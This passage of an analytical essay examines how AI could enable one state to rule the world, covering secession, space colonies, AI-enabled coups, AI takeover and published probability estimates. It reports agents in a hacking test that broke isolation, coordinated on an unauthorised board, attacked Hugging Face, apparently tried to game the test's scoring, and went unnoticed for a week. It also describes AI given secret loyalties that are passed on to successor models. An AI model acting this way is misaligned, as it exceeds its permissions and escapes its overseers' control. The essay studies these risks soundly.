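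Better defences could let a province or a small country break away, much as nuclear weapons now let North Korea defy far richer states. A victor would start with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but would have to stop its subjects from getting any later invention that favoured defenders. If somebody discovered a cheap way to shoot down drones, for example, a region could become independent before the central government could counter it.

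Settlements beyond Earth would be harder to control. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so officials on Earth could still supervise a colony there. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so a government that ordered a colony there to disarm would wait more than eight years for a reply, and reinforcements would take much longer. Assadi suggests that over many generations, colonists who used everything they had to reproduce and claim more space might outnumber those with any other aim.

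The government could ban such voyages, most easily while it controlled every launch site. It could also send only AI with the same locked-in goals as its own. Separate copies would then act alike without orders as long as those goals stayed fixed, but they would become the government's rivals if the goals changed.

### A coup inside the winning state

The government that gained the advantage might not end up with the power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group could use AI to seize a state, even an established democracy. If AI could do the jobs of soldiers and officials, the plotters would no longer need to win them over.

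They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him, and that therefore obey him when he breaks the law.
- Somebody who helps to build the AI gives it a secret loyalty. If that AI then helps to design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the armed forces might install one without knowing.
- A few people have sole access to the most capable systems, and use them to plan a coup, hack their opponents or design weapons before anyone else can respond.

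A secret government project to win the AI race would make all three easier. It would give only a few people access to the best models, hide the models from courts and journalists, and connect them to weapons. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers make AI refuse to help with coups, let outsiders test it for secret loyalties, and share access among several institutions. Forethought also recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. These measures would also help prevent a world takeover, because a government that shared its best AI with other countries would have a smaller lead over them.

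A coup could happen before or after the conquest. Officers who seized power in Washington or Beijing just before the AI was ready would inherit the advantage, and might be more willing to use it than the people they had removed. After a conquest, a successful coup would bring control of the whole world, and no foreign government would be left to shelter the losers or impose sanctions on the winners.

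### AI that does not obey

The AI itself could also take power. From 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

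The agents coordinated on a large scale without permission, and their owner did not find out for a week. But there is no sign that they were seeking power. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. They had also been told to hack, which made it easier for them to exceed what they were allowed to do. OpenAI contained them once it understood what had happened.

A state might isolate its systems better than OpenAI did. But it would also use them to break into foreign computers every day, so its officials could have trouble telling an unauthorised attack from an authorised one. Hugging Face published what had happened to it, but an enemy government that discovered such an attack might say nothing, or retaliate. Mistakes would be much harder to reverse if the AI controlled weapons and factories. The incident is good evidence that isolation can fail, but it is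 only weak evidence about whether a far more capable AI would try to rule.

Rendall and colleagues write that a decisive advantage could let one state replace the anarchy among nations with a hierarchy, but that a superintelligence beyond human control "might itself become the hierarch". A world ruled by such a superintelligence, or by a handful of plotters, could still be a singleton, but the government that began the project would not be in charge.

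Making AI more obedient reduces the risk that it will mutiny but increases the risk that its operator will use it to carry out a coup. An AI that refused unlawful orders would make a coup harder, but its makers would have to trust its judgement of what was lawful.

### Published estimates of lasting world rule

Caplan gives the most explicit estimate, a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. He repeated the figure on Econlib in August 2008.

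| Estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | World totalitarian government within 1,000 years that lasts at least 1,000 | 5% |
| Caplan, if the number of countries does not fall | The same | 0.1% |
| Caplan, if the number of countries falls to one | The same | 25% |
| Caplan, if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | The same | 3% |
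| Caplan, if governments extensively regulate the same screening | The same | 10% |
| Bostrom, 2005 | A singleton of any kind, at any date | More than 50% |

Caplan's numbers do not fit well with his text. He writes that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least 50%, his figure of 25% for that case would alone give a total of at least 12.5%, more than twice his overall estimate of 5%. For the total to be 5%, the chance that the number of countries falls to one could be no more than about 20%.

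80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* judges such outcomes not particularly likely, though it gives no number. It cites serious technical obstacles and resistance from the regime's citizens and the rest of the world. A government that had already taken over the world would face resistance only from its own citizens. In 2019, Kokotajlo estimated a 30% or greater chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world, but his estimate did not cover whether its rule would last.

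None of these figures is an estimate of the chance that one government takes over after a breakthrough and then keeps power. Caplan's comes closest, but he expects any world government to begin democratically. In a footnote, he finds Bostrom's breakthrough route highly implausible because modern communications would prevent the first country from keeping its monopoly long enough. His 5% therefore includes almost no chance of a sudden takeover. It also leaves out milder dictatorships, which he says have historically been quite durable, and any world government that lasted less than a thousand years.
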